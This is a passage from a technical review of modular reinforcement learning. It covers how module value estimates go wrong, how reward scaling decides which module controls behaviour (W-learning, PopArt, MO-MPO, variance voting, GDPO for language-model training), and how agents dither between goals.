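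They tested the methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, each of 75 spots holds a fruit with probability one half, and two ghosts move at random. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives a reward of -10. The game ends when the last fruit is eaten or after 300 steps. Each fruit had a module that observed only Pac-Boy's position, and each ghost had a module that observed the positions of Pac-Boy and that ghost. About 40 modules were active at the start of a game, and all of them used lookup tables.

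| Modules | γ | Result after 50 rounds of 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal; learned slightly faster and finished about 20 steps sooner than empathic |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stopped there until a ghost came close |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Fair scores, but rarely ate all the fruit because it kept away from distant ghosts |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal, though it had some trouble with the last fruits |

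The second row confirms the theory. An agent with correct values for every module scored barely better than a single learner with a simple linear estimate, and more training would not have helped. It still dodged the ghosts perfectly, probably because a ghost's penalty of 10 outweighs the nearby fruits, so the ghost module usually does control the next step when a ghost is a threat. The egocentric assumption is nearly true for a module that controls the agent whenever the choice of action greatly affects that module's reward.

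The first row gives the best argument for egocentric modules, since a low discount factor removed the trap without any visible drawback. The discount factor of 0.4 is above one third, the limit that guarantees no trap, but below one half, the limit when the agent needs a wall on one side to stay still. However, such a low discount factor makes distant rewards almost vanish. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.39 with γ at 0.9 but only 0.0003 with γ at 0.4. With random noise added to every reward, the egocentric modules could no longer detect distant fruit. The empathic modules did better, even when their noise had a hundred times the variance.

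Some of the team's results favour egocentric values for another reason, which is that a network can learn them more easily. The team trained a small neural network to predict exact values for a 5 by 5 grid with five fruits, from only 1,000 example states, and then had an agent move to the neighbouring cell with the highest prediction. With perfect predictions, the true discounted return would have given much better behaviour than the egocentric sum. But the network learned the true return badly and the egocentric sum more easily, and it learned fastest with a separate output for each fruit. The egocentric sum may therefore be the better training target at moderate discount factors, though its advantage disappeared when γ came close to 1, because of attractors.

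### The error in networks that learn by trial

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with the egocentric update, the Sarsa update and their own joint update on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15. The egocentric agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. The cause is the same as in the two-goal example. Stepping onto the treasure ends the episode, so the treasure head's value for that step is 15 and the gold head's is 0. For walking into the wall, the treasure head's value is 14.85 and the gold head's is most of the gold's 10. The other two agents learned the best policy, and their heads' values came close to the true ones.

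These networks had one input per cell and no hidden layer, so they were equivalent to lookup tables. In Lunar Lander, where the heads shared no more than one hidden layer of 64 units, the egocentric agent got steadily worse and learned to crash. It favoured doing nothing over firing an engine, since ending the episode quickly avoids the penalties for fuel and speed. The researchers attributed this decline to optimising each head separately.

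They also found very large positive values in heads that can only receive penalties, and traced these to their training algorithm. It produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified. This is a separate problem from egocentric overestimation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related one, maximisation bias, in which noise alone makes the largest of several estimates too high. In its example, one choice leads to many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. After a few tries, some of these actions appear to have positive average rewards, so the agent wrongly prefers that choice. More data reduces this bias by reducing the noise, but it does not remove egocentric overestimation.

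The Lunar Lander failure therefore doesn't show how much harm the egocentric assumption does by itself. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder sign error in the same game, even though all their heads evaluate the joint policy. The predicted value of the crash penalty kept drifting above zero. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to read but did not affect how well the agent learned. This is weak evidence that small sign errors alone do not make a lander fail.

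### What the cure costs

A module that evaluates the joint policy learns values that depend on every other module. In the three-goal example, the north module's value for setting out is 0.9 if the agent visits its goal first, 0.59 if second, after the east goal, and 0.39 if last. Adding a fourth goal, raising another module's rewards or replacing the arbiter can change the order, and then the north module's old values are wrong. An egocentric module would still value a step north at 0.9, because the shortest way to its goal has not changed.

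A designer can therefore train egocentric modules separately and reuse them. In *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2016) tried this in Pac-Boy, using Q-learning modules with a discount factor of 0.4. They trained the ghost modules, the fruit modules or both on the moves of a random player, then put them into the full game, where the remaining modules learned. The agents with trained modules had a clear head start over one that learned everything from scratch. This was an easy test because the maze and the rewards stayed the same.

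The value of reuse also depends on the arbiter. Arbi-Q never sums its modules' values, so a designer can reuse egocentric modules without this error. Under the summed-value rule, a designer could train modules egocentrically and then continue training them with the joint update inside the finished agent. This would probably save much of the relearning, but Laroche and colleagues did not test it.

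### Whether the modules settle

Egocentric and agnostic modules have the stronger guarantee of convergence. Laroche and colleagues state that they converge under any fixed arbiter if each module's next state depends only on its own present state and the agent's action, and if the learning method would converge for a single learner. Pac-Boy's fruit modules meet the first condition, since the next position depends only on the present one and the move. What one module learns does not affect the values another converges to. The guarantee covers only the modules' own values, however, and the agent that stopped in the centre of the maze satisfied its conditions.

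Empathic modules converge on the best policy for the whole agent if all of them observe the full state. Their updates then add up to ordinary Q-learning on the overall reward, much as Sarsa modules add up to a single Sarsa learner. There is no convergence proof for modules that observe only part of the state, because they have to predict the arbiter's action. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments the method always converged, within about 200,000 steps in Pac-Boy.

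The underlying difficulty is circular dependence between modules. Van Seijen's team illustrated it with a robot that catches falling fruit in a basket on a movable arm. If the body module is rewarded for standing under the fruit, it learns without regard to the arm, and the arm module can converge once the body module has. If the body module is rewarded for a catch and the arm module for holding the basket under the fruit, each keeps changing the problem the other is learning. A designer can train the modules one at a time, freezing the others, but because their rewards differ, repeated rounds may never converge. A single round gives a definite result, which depends on the starting policies and the order of training.

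Modules that all observe the full state avoid this circularity because the sum of their values converges first. Juozapaitis and colleagues' proof for lookup tables relies on this. After a finite number of updates, each head is in effect evaluating one fixed policy, which is much easier. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar argument for teams of agents that must avoid collisions. One head chooses the actions, and another learns the expected collision cost of those actions. The cost head converges once the controlling head's policy has stabilised.

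### Evaluating each policy on every reward

A different correction keeps the separately trained policies but evaluates each of them on all the rewards. It uses successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017 for transfer between tasks. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as meals and hawk attacks. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows that policy. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains that multiplying these totals by the weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under any such reward, without further learning.

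For example, suppose Food's policy leads to 0.8 discounted meals and 0.1 attacks, and Safety's policy leads to 0.2 meals and no attacks. If a meal is worth 1 and an attack −5, Food's policy is worth 0.3 and Safety's 0.2. If an attack is worth −10 instead, Food's policy is worth −0.2, so Safety's is now better, and neither module has to relearn anything.

The agent then chooses its action by generalised policy improvement:

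max over a of max over i of Q^{π_i}(s, a)

Here Q^{π_i} is the value of module i's policy under the overall reward. This resembles the highest-value rule, except that each value includes the policy's effect on the other modules' rewards. In the three-goal example, each policy heads for its own goal. Moving toward it immediately is worth 0.9, and staying for one step first is worth 0.81, so the agent moves. Because it chooses again at each step, it also goes on to the other goals. The rule never adds up futures that exclude one another, because it takes the maximum of sums rather than the sum of maxima that egocentric modules take.

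*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both state that the composed policy performs at least as well as every stored policy. This guarantee is weaker than the one for empathic modules with full information, because the best stored policy may be far from the best possible one. It also assumes accurate values. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies two further assumptions, that the environment's dynamics stay the same and that there is a single decision maker. An arbiter with one body meets the second assumption, but a team whose members each compose their own policies does not.

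The method evaluates each module's policy on every module's reward, so n modules require n² estimates. Pac-Boy's 77 modules would need 5,929. Estimating how often a fruit policy meets a ghost also requires tracking the ghost's position, which removes some of the benefit of small modules. Adding a module to n existing ones requires 2n + 1 new estimates, but the old ones remain valid. By comparison, egocentric modules need one new estimate, while Sarsa modules may all need to relearn.

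### Testing the two errors in a large network

In a large network, egocentric heads learn stable targets for the wrong policy. Joint heads evaluate the right policy, but their targets move whenever any head changes. The Sony agent of MacGlashan and colleagues and the robots with several critics show that heads evaluating one shared policy can train well at scale. Their designers did not train egocentric versions for comparison, so these systems don't show which problem is worse.

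The lookup-table results don't carry over directly. In the three-goal example, staying beats moving by γ(2γ − 1)(1 − γ), which is 0.072 when γ is 0.9 and 0.0097 when γ is 0.99. At γ = 0.99 the totals are close to 3, so an estimation error of 1% could let the agent leave in one training run and make it stay in the next. The pull towards the wrong state would remain, but its effect on the score could be hard to predict.

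A good test would keep the network, the division of the reward and the summed-value rule fixed, and change only whether the target is egocentric, agnostic or joint. It would need many training runs at several discount factors, up to at least 0.99, with each method tuned separately. Researchers should record the score and compare each head's prediction with the reward it later receives, since a gap that persists after long training suggests that the egocentric assumption is the cause. They should also replace one reward halfway through training and count the steps until each agent recovers. If the joint heads recover nearly as fast as the egocentric ones, there is little reason left to accept the egocentric heads' overestimation.

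## How reward scale decides which module dominates

Accurate Q-values alone do not decide which module prevails, because the size of each module's reward matters too. Suppose the designer doubles all of Food's rewards. Its values in the three-module table become 20, 2 and 10, so it still ranks the open ground (X) above the hedge (Z) and the hedge above the burrow (Y). But under the summed-value rule, the totals for X, Y and Z change from 14, 17 and 15 to 24, 18 and 20, and the robot crosses the open ground instead of going home. The other rules also respond to the size of Food's rewards:

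| Rule | Food halved | Food unchanged | Food doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-value | Y | Y | X |
| W-learning | Y | X | X |
| Highest-value | Y | X | X |
| Pure worst-loss | Z | Z | X |

A trained switch such as Arbi-Q receives no values from the modules, so it would choose the same action in all three columns.

### Strength and the gap between rewards

Humphrys proved a simple result for modules with two reward levels, r_high when a good event happens and r_low on every other step. Let A be the discounted number of good steps that the module expects after its own preferred action, and B the discounted number of other steps. The action is then worth A r_high + B r_low. If the agent obeys the leader instead, the module expects A′ good steps and B′ others. Both futures contain the same number of steps, so A + B equals A′ + B′, and the module's loss is:

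W = (A − A′) × (r_high − r_low)

A module's W-value is therefore proportional to the gap between its two rewards. The sign of A − A′ doesn't depend on the rewards, so changing them doesn't change which action the module prefers, as long as r_high stays the larger of the two.

Suppose that overruling a module delays one good event by a step, and γ is 0.6. Then A − A′ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the module's loss is 0.4 times the difference between its two rewards. A module with rewards of 10 and 9 would lose 0.4, one with rewards of 2 and 0 would lose 0.8, and one with rewards of 8 and 5 would lose 1.2. The module with the largest rewards is therefore the weakest of the three under W-learning.

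With three reward levels, changing one of them can also change which action the module prefers. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 at every step, while another brings nothing for four steps, then a single large reward, and 1 at every step after that. With γ at 0.6, the module prefers the first action until the large reward exceeds about 17.8. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

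Because Q-values scale with rewards, Humphrys saved time by having each module learn its Q-values once, with a reward of 1, and then multiplying them to make the module stronger or weaker. He could not do the same with W-values, because a stronger module may win control of more states, which changes the losses the other modules face. Multiplying every module's rewards by the same number does not change which module wins, so only the ratios between their reward scales matter.

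### The predator module's rise in the ant world

Humphrys's simulated ant, which gathers food on a small grid with a wandering predator, shows how much these ratios matter. Keeping the modules and their senses the same, he searched for one set of rewards that made the ant good at gathering food and another that made it good at avoiding the predator.

| | Food-gathering ant | Predator-avoiding ant |
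|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking up food | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| Reward for reaching the nest | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Reward for shaking off the predator | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| States won by the food module | 49.27% | 35.22% |
| States won by the nest module | 34.97% | 15.78% |
| States won by the predator module | 15.75% | 49.01% |

In the second ant, the predator module controls most states in which the predator is visible, for example when the ant is empty-handed and no food is in sight. When no predator is visible, the food and nest modules compete as if the predator module did not exist, and the ant forages as before. The other modules' rewards also differ slightly between the two ants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the predator's reward, but that reward changed by far the most.

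The predator module's reward became about seven times larger, but its largest W-value rose only from 0.037 to 0.162, a little over four times. For one direction of the predator, the module's W-value fell from 0.018 to 0.002. The proportionality result assumes that the leader stays the same, but here the leaders changed. A designer therefore cannot predict from a reward alone how much of the state space a module will win.

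Some priorities came from unintended details of the implementation. When the food-gathering ant was carrying food and a predator was visible, the nest module always won if the nest lay in a diagonal direction. Otherwise, the nest and predator modules each won some of the states. Humphrys traced this to his code for compass directions, which rounded every in-between angle to the nearest straight direction (north, east, south or west). A diagonal reading was therefore exact, and an ant that followed it would reach the nest without turning. The nest module's values were more certain in diagonal directions, and its W-values there were between 0.041 and 0.083, compared with at most 0.012 in the straight directions. The predator module's highest W-value was 0.037, so it could win only when the nest lay in a straight direction.

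### Modules that drop out

The house robot shows the same gap between reward and strength. These are the largest W-values in the best robot that used W-learning on partial states:

| Module | Reward | Largest W-value |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.60 | 0.499 |
| Identification | 0.54 | 0.240 |
| Dirt | 0.93 | 0.177 |
| Fire | 0.67 | 0.078 |
| Family | 0.67 | no more than 0.017 |

The stranger module can be the strongest despite its middling reward because it earns that reward on every step that a known stranger stays in view, so losing sight of one forfeits a lot of reward. The fire module earns its reward only once per fire. The family module has the same reward as the fire module but earns it on nearly every step whatever the robot does, so it usually loses little reward when the robot follows another module.

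The identification module's W-values were negative, between −0.112 and −0.193, in the seven directions where the stranger module did its work for it. Humphrys gives three reasons why a module can get more reward under another module than it predicted for its own action:

- The module lacks a sense or an action that it needs, and another module has it. The ant's food module, for example, cannot sense the nest.
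- The module's observations do not contain everything that determines what happens next, so it cannot learn the best policy for its own reward.
- The module has had only a few samples, and they were unusually good.

More experience removes only the last of these causes.

If a module has dropped out and its W-value is negative, a larger reward makes that value more negative for as long as the same module leads. Raising the food reward would increase the W-value of the ant's food module when the ant is empty-handed, but lower it once the ant is carrying food. A designer who triples the reward of a module that rarely wins may therefore make no difference in the states that prompted the change.

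This is one reason the share of states a module wins is a poor measure of its influence. Humphrys gave two others. A few critical states can matter more than many that the agent rarely visits. And a weak module may win states only because its action already suits the dominant module, which would win them back if the weak module chose a different action. In that case the dominant module effectively controls those states too.

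A better way to measure a module's influence would be to remove it, let the others settle again, and count how often the agent acts differently in the states it visits. This would correctly show that a module that wins unopposed has almost no influence. It would still understate the influence of a module like identification, whose goal another module happens to serve, so a designer should also measure how much reward each module collects.

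### The dispute over standardising

One response to all this is to remove the units. An arbiter could divide each module's loss by σ_i, the standard deviation of that module's Q-values over the available actions:

W_i = [ Q_i(s, a_i) − Q_i(s, a_k) ] / σ_i

Multiplying a module's rewards by any positive number scales the numerator and σ_i equally, so W_i stays the same. In the three-module table, Food's loss from going home is 9 / 3.68 = 2.444, and Safety's loss from crossing the open ground is 6 / 2.45 = 2.449. Safety's loss is slightly larger, so the robot goes home. It would still go home if the designer multiplied Food's rewards by two or by a thousand.

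Humphrys rejected this kind of scaling because it locks in the inequalities between modules instead of making them equally strong. If the robot is starving, the designer can no longer help it by raising the food reward. He accepted that unscaled modules need rewards on a common scale, since a designer has to balance the modules anyway to get good behaviour.

People who combine modules from different authors, or rewards in different physical units, have the opposite problem. They don't want a module's strength to depend on whether its author used metres or millimetres. The arbiter can satisfy both groups by standardising the values and then multiplying them by a weight the designer chooses, which gives the designer control that doesn't depend on the units. Researchers still disagree about what the arbiter should standardise, over which states, and what happens as those quantities change during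 training.

### PopArt: rescaling what the network learns

In a neural network, reward scale affects learning as well as the choice of action. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the size of a network's targets quadruples the updates to its lower layers under ordinary gradient descent. If several heads share those layers, a head with large rewards can dominate what the layers learn, even if the designer later gives it a small weight.

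Their method, PopArt, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y, and trains the network to predict the normalised target:

(Y − μ) / σ, where μ ← (1 − β) μ + β Y and σ² = ν − μ², with ν ← (1 − β) ν + β Y²

The step size β controls how quickly the estimates follow the data. The network's normalised output g gives the real value as σg + μ. Changing μ and σ would therefore change every prediction, so PopArt adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same moment:

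w_new = (σ / σ_new) w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

For example, if μ is 0, σ is 1 and g is 5, the prediction is 5. If the new estimates are μ = 20 and σ = 10, the correction changes g to −1.5, and the prediction is still 10 × (−1.5) + 20 = 5.

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested single learners on 57 Atari games. The usual agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a ghost worth up to 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted as much as a pellet. Replacing clipping with PopArt gave performance at least as good in 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%. The agent's behavior changed a great deal in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points at once and advanced it to the next level, but it scored less in the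 long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. So even without an arbiter, the relative sizes of rewards determined which goal the agent pursued.

Later work kept separate statistics for separate goals. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the method to an agent that learns many tasks, with a β of 0.0003 that needed no tuning. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes agents that have several value heads and normalise each one separately. It also reports that with only one head, the optimiser Adam seems to cancel many of the scale differences. Adam adjusts each parameter's step to the usual size of its gradients, but it receives only the sum of the heads' gradients, so it probably cannot correct an imbalance between them.

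PopArt does not settle the dispute about arbitration, because it restores each head's value to its original scale at the output. An arbiter that sums those values will still favour the module with larger rewards. If the arbiter summed the normalised outputs instead, it would be using standardised values, and the designer would need to supply weights.

### Limiting each objective's influence

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, let the designer set how far each objective may change the policy, instead of how much its reward is worth. Their method, MO-MPO, trains one critic per objective, and all the critics evaluate the agent's current policy. Each update then goes as follows:

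1. For each objective k, the method calculates an improved set of action probabilities: q_k(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × e^(Q_k(s, a) / η_k).
2. It picks the temperature η_k so that q_k differs from the old policy π_old by no more than a limit ε_k. The measure of difference is KL divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they move apart.
3. It trains a single new policy to match all the q_k together.

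Multiplying an objective's rewards by 20 also multiplies its Q-values and its η_k by 20, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio between the limits ε_k sets the objectives' priorities, and an objective with a limit of 0 has no influence.

The simplest test had one state, three actions and two objectives. The comparison method added the objectives' values using fixed weights. With the first objective's rewards multiplied by 20, the weighted agent chose the action best for that objective even when the second had nine times the weight. The rescaling did not change MO-MPO's choices.

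They then trained a simulated humanoid with 21 joints to run while using little energy. When they made the energy penalty ten times larger, the weighted agents no longer ran well, but the MO-MPO agents still did. They scored each method by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs its policies cover. With the larger penalty, MO-MPO scored 6.9 × 10⁷ and the weighted method scored 2.6 × 10⁷. With the original penalty, the scores were much closer, at 5.9 × 10⁶ for MO-MPO and 5.0 × 10⁶ for the weighted method. Scores cannot be compared across the two penalties because they use different reference points. On a task that imitated recorded human movement, where the objectives mostly agreed, the weighted method scored higher.

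Dividing the energy weight by ten would have exactly cancelled the change for the weighted method, so these tests show that its settings are fragile, not that it cannot express the right priority. MO-MPO still has an advantage, because a designer often doesn't know the sizes of the rewards in advance. The drawback is that an objective with very little at stake can influence the policy as strongly as its limit allows. If its Q-values are nearly the same for every action, η_k shrinks until the small differences affect the policy, and some of those differences may be errors in the critic.

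### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, arrived at a similar problem from ethics. Their agent is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory acts as a module with its own reward and a credence C_i, the probability that the designer assigns to it. Adding up the theories' rewards would give more influence to a theory whose rewards happened to be expressed in larger numbers. They instead wanted each theory to have "proportional say", meaning influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its reward scale.

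They first tried giving each theory an equal budget of votes to spend over an episode. But theories that voted tactically put everything on their favourite action, so the agent could miss a good compromise, and a theory with more at stake gained no extra influence. They therefore calculated the votes directly from the Q-values:

vote for action a = Σ_i C_i × [ Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s) ] / √(σ_i² + ε)

Here μ_i(s) is theory i's average Q-value over the actions in state s, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. σ_i² is the variance of theory i's Q-values across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters.

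If the state in the three-module table were the only one, equal credences would send the robot home. The food module would need more than half of the total credence to send the robot across the open ground, regardless of the size of the food rewards.

Variance voting averages each module's variance over states, which preserves the differences in stakes that standardising in each state removes. Suppose a module's two actions are worth 10 and 0 in one state and 0.1 and 0 in another. Standardising in each state gives votes of 1 and −1 in both. If the agent visits the two states equally often, variance voting gives votes of about 1.41 and −1.41 in the first state and 0.014 and −0.014 in the second.

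Normalizing by σ_i also gives a module very large votes on rare concerns. If a fire module has 10 at stake in one state out of a hundred and nothing at stake in the rest, then σ_i is 0.5 and its votes during a fire are 10 and −10. A designer may want this. But if the robot learns to prevent fires and meets that state only once in ten thousand steps, σ_i falls to 0.05 and the votes grow to 100 and −100. The module's priority in an emergency would rise tenfold, although the credences have not changed and a fire is no worse than before.

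Ecoffet and Lehman trained the modules with Sarsa because Q-learning would make their values too optimistic. If the variances stay constant, the agent is equivalent to a single Sarsa learner whose reward is the weighted sum of the modules' rewards, so it converges whenever the variances do, as they did in the experiments. In general, though, the variances and the states the agent visits depend on each other. Variance voting also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no fixed rule can combine with all the other conditions. For example, adding a terrible action that nobody would choose increases a module's variance and so weakens its vote on all the other actions.

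### Separate rewards in language-model training

The same problem has recently appeared in the training of language models, where developers reward a model for several things at once, such as a correct answer, the right format and a short response. There are no modules and no arbiter when the finished model runs, so the scale of each reward matters only during training. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, adds up each answer's rewards, and standardises the totals:

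advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO* that normalizing the total score in this way discards information. If two answers score 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they score 0 and 2, because the second answer satisfies two rewards instead of one, the advantages are the same.

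The method standardises each reward separately within the group, adds the results with optional weights, and standardises the sum over the whole batch. In the example, the answer that satisfies both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41 before the batch standardisation, twice that of an answer that satisfies only one.

Standardising each reward separately also changes their relative priority. In one of the team's tasks, calling software tools, correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and correct format earned either 0 or 1. Suppose one answer scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format, while another scores −3 and 1. GRPO favours the first answer, which totals 3, over the second, which totals −2. With separate standardising and equal weights, the two rewards cancel, and the training signal is 0 for both answers. Under GRPO, the larger range for correctness had given it priority, whether or not the developers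 intended it.

In the team's experiments, the method outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On tool use, the typical model across five training runs scored higher on both correctness and format. On problems from a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for one model and up to 2.3% higher for another. Two 2025 methods, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, kept the summed reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. On tool use, this approach matched the new method's gains in correctness but did not converge on the format reward.

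Other teams adopted the method within months. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it for a model that rewrites prompts for image generation.

Weights on standardised rewards still did not guarantee the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward was much easier to earn than the others, the model often concentrated on that one regardless of the weights. They had more success by paying the easy reward only when the important one had passed a threshold:

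r_easy counts only if r_important ≥ t

This resembles the thresholded ranking of safety above other goals, and it produced better results on the important objective than a larger weight did. A reward's influence evidently depends on how quickly the model can learn to earn it, which cannot be determined from the reward's size.

### Priorities when rewards drift

Reward sizes can change during training for reasons that call for different responses. If an engineer starts recording the distance that a penalty depends on in millimetres instead of centimetres, the agent's priorities should stay the same. But if the hawks become ten times as deadly, Safety should gain influence. If both changes multiply Safety's penalty by ten, the agent receives identical rewards, so an arbiter that works only from the rewards cannot respond correctly to both. A raw sum treats every change in size as a change in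 what matters, while a standardising method treats it as a change of units.

Reward scales also change because the agent improves. As the variance-voting example showed, a module can gain influence because its emergencies become rare. The same can happen when rewards are standardised separately. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a question. If four have the wrong format, each of those four gets a standardised format score of −0.94. If only one is wrong, its score is −2.47, and if none is wrong, the format reward has no effect. With a raw sum, the weights stay fixed, but a module that learns early can still keep the agent away from states where a slower module would learn what rewards are available.

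Most of the experiments described above changed the scale before training and compared the finished agents, as Simpkins and Isbell did with the rabbit's wolf module and Abdolmaleki and colleagues did with the humanoid's energy penalty. To test predictability, researchers could change the scale partway through training. They could train four foraging robots with the same modules, one each under a raw sum, standardising in each state, variance voting and MO-MPO, and choose the settings so that all four start with the same trade-off. They could measure that trade-off as the smallest meal for which a robot will cross open ground at a given distance from a hawk, using a fixed set of test states excluded from training.

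They should then make three separate changes, with many training runs for each. The first multiplies Safety's reward by ten only to change its units, the second makes each attack ten times as harmful, and the third makes attacks ten times rarer without changing the harm. A method with predictable priorities would return to the old trade-off after the change of units. It would also do so after attacks became rarer overall, provided that the risk in the test states stayed the same. If attacks became more harmful, it would require a much larger meal to justify the same risk. The raw sum should fail when the units change, and the standardising methods should fail when the harm changes unless the designer also adjusts their weights. The most informative comparison is how variance voting handles rarer attacks, because its formula suggests that Safety would gain influence even though the world had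 become safer.

The researchers should also record how abruptly the trade-off between modules shifts. Humphrys expected that small changes in the ratio between modules could cause sudden drops in performance when a module became just too weak to win control in a crucial state. Two arbiters could end up with the same average priorities even though, under one of them, the robot ignored hawks for a period.

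## Switching between goals and finishing them

An agent can weigh its modules correctly and still waste most of its time by switching between them too often. The arbitration rules do not prevent this, since each one chooses again at every step. *Related work*, a chapter of Humphrys's thesis, illustrates the problem with an animal from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. The animal is hungry and thirsty, with food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and eats, but as soon as its hunger drops below its thirst, it sets off on the long walk south and is starving again before it arrives.

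Minsky's animal is dithering, which means switching between goals so often that it completes none of them. The opposite is persistence, staying with a goal until it is complete or no longer worth pursuing. An animal with too much persistence would walk past a stream on its way to food, so it also needs enough opportunism to make a small diversion and drink.

Dithering can kill an animal that has plenty of food and water. As an invented example, suppose food and water are ten steps apart, each need grows by 1 per step, and a step spent eating or drinking lowers the matching need by 5. An animal that always serves its larger need takes one bite, walks ten steps, takes one drink and walks back. Each round trip takes 22 steps and leaves both needs 17 higher, so the animal eventually dies. An animal that always stays until it is satisfied spends about seven steps eating and seven drinking per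 round trip, and neither need rises above 27.

### Minimum periods, momentum and switching costs

One solution is to give each module control for a minimum time. Minsky's animal would survive if it ate for at least seven steps on every visit. But if the food and water were twenty steps apart, it would need fourteen, so a minimum that works for one distance can be too short for a longer one. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, or the animal will keep eating when a hawk appears.

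Ethologists have usually explained persistence by positive feedback, in which performing an activity strengthens the tendency to continue it. Eating makes the animal less hungry but also adds to its tendency to eat, so it doesn't stop as soon as its thirst exceeds its hunger. In 1985, Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida published a model of this kind for switching between two activities. In the example, the current activity would need a bonus of about 17 for the animal to survive, or about 33 if the distance doubled.

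Bruce Blumberg's 1994 model for animated creatures combined inhibition with fatigue. The current activity inhibits the others, so another activity needs a clear advantage to take over, which reduces dithering. Fatigue makes a switch more likely the longer the current activity goes on. This addresses the opposite problem, in which an important activity such as feeding never gives way to a minor one such as cleaning.

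The ethologist David McFarland also wrote of the cost of switching, the time between two activities when nothing useful happens. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning have directly penalized agents for switching between options, which are skills that run until a termination rule ends them. When an agent learns the termination rule from reward alone, its options tend to shrink to a single step, because an agent that reconsiders at every step can in principle do at least as well as one that doesn't. In 2018 Jean Harb, Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues penalized their agent with a "deliberation cost" each time it ended an option. The agent then has a reason to end an option only if the best alternative is better by more than the penalty, and options lasted longer in their Atari experiments.

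Unlike a minimum period on each goal, a penalty for switching still lets an animal stop eating to flee a hawk, because the gain from fleeing is far larger than the penalty. But the penalty is in units of reward, so multiplying all the rewards by ten makes a fixed penalty one-tenth as large relative to them.

### Values that reflect distance

Humphrys rejected time-based switching. When control changes in W-learning, the agent's state has changed, so a researcher can find out which module won the new state and why. He thought that effects like fatigue could also come from the state, for example from a hunger sense that has a one in ten chance of rising at each step. State-based switching requires a goal to become less urgent after the agent has served it for a long time, or the other goals to become more urgent. He called that a weak assumption, but it doesn't always hold. For example, the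 house robot's stranger module can earn reward for as long as it keeps a stranger in view.

His diagnosis of Minsky's animal, which he took from a 1994 paper by Sahota, was that it acts only on the urgency of its needs and ignores how far away the food and water are. Q-values already include distance. Suppose a module can collect a reward of 1 on this step. If the agent obeys another module instead, it can still collect the reward on the next step, when it is worth γ. Its loss is:

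W = 1 − γ

If the reward is two steps away, the module expects γ if the agent obeys it and γ² if not, so its loss is:

W = γ − γ² = γ(1 − γ)

For a reward n steps away, the loss is γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that is 0.1 at one step and 0.09 at two, so a module's W-value grows as the agent approaches the module's goal. Each step towards the goal makes the agent more likely to take the next one. Humphrys noted that this is also positive feedback, but it comes from the agent's position, not from the time it has spent on the goal.

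Being closer to its goal gives a module only a small advantage when the discount factor is high, though. At 0.9, a module two steps from its goal beats a module one step away if the farther goal's reward is more than 11% larger. The reward must be about 1% larger at 0.99 and 67% larger at 0.6, the value Humphrys used.

Humphrys also wanted rewards to grow with need. In his solution to the cleaning problem, a meal gives the food module a larger reward when the animal is very hungry, and the cleaning module gets a larger reward when the animal is very dirty. The animal then cleans itself only when it is very dirty and not hungry. But the same design makes water more attractive to a very thirsty animal that is already eating. Humphrys expected a slightly hungry animal to go on eating even when it was very thirsty, if it could see food but no water. In his calculation, unseen water is only one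 step further away than visible water. With γ at 0.9, the animal keeps eating only if the reward for drinking when very thirsty is no more than 11% above the reward for eating when slightly hungry.

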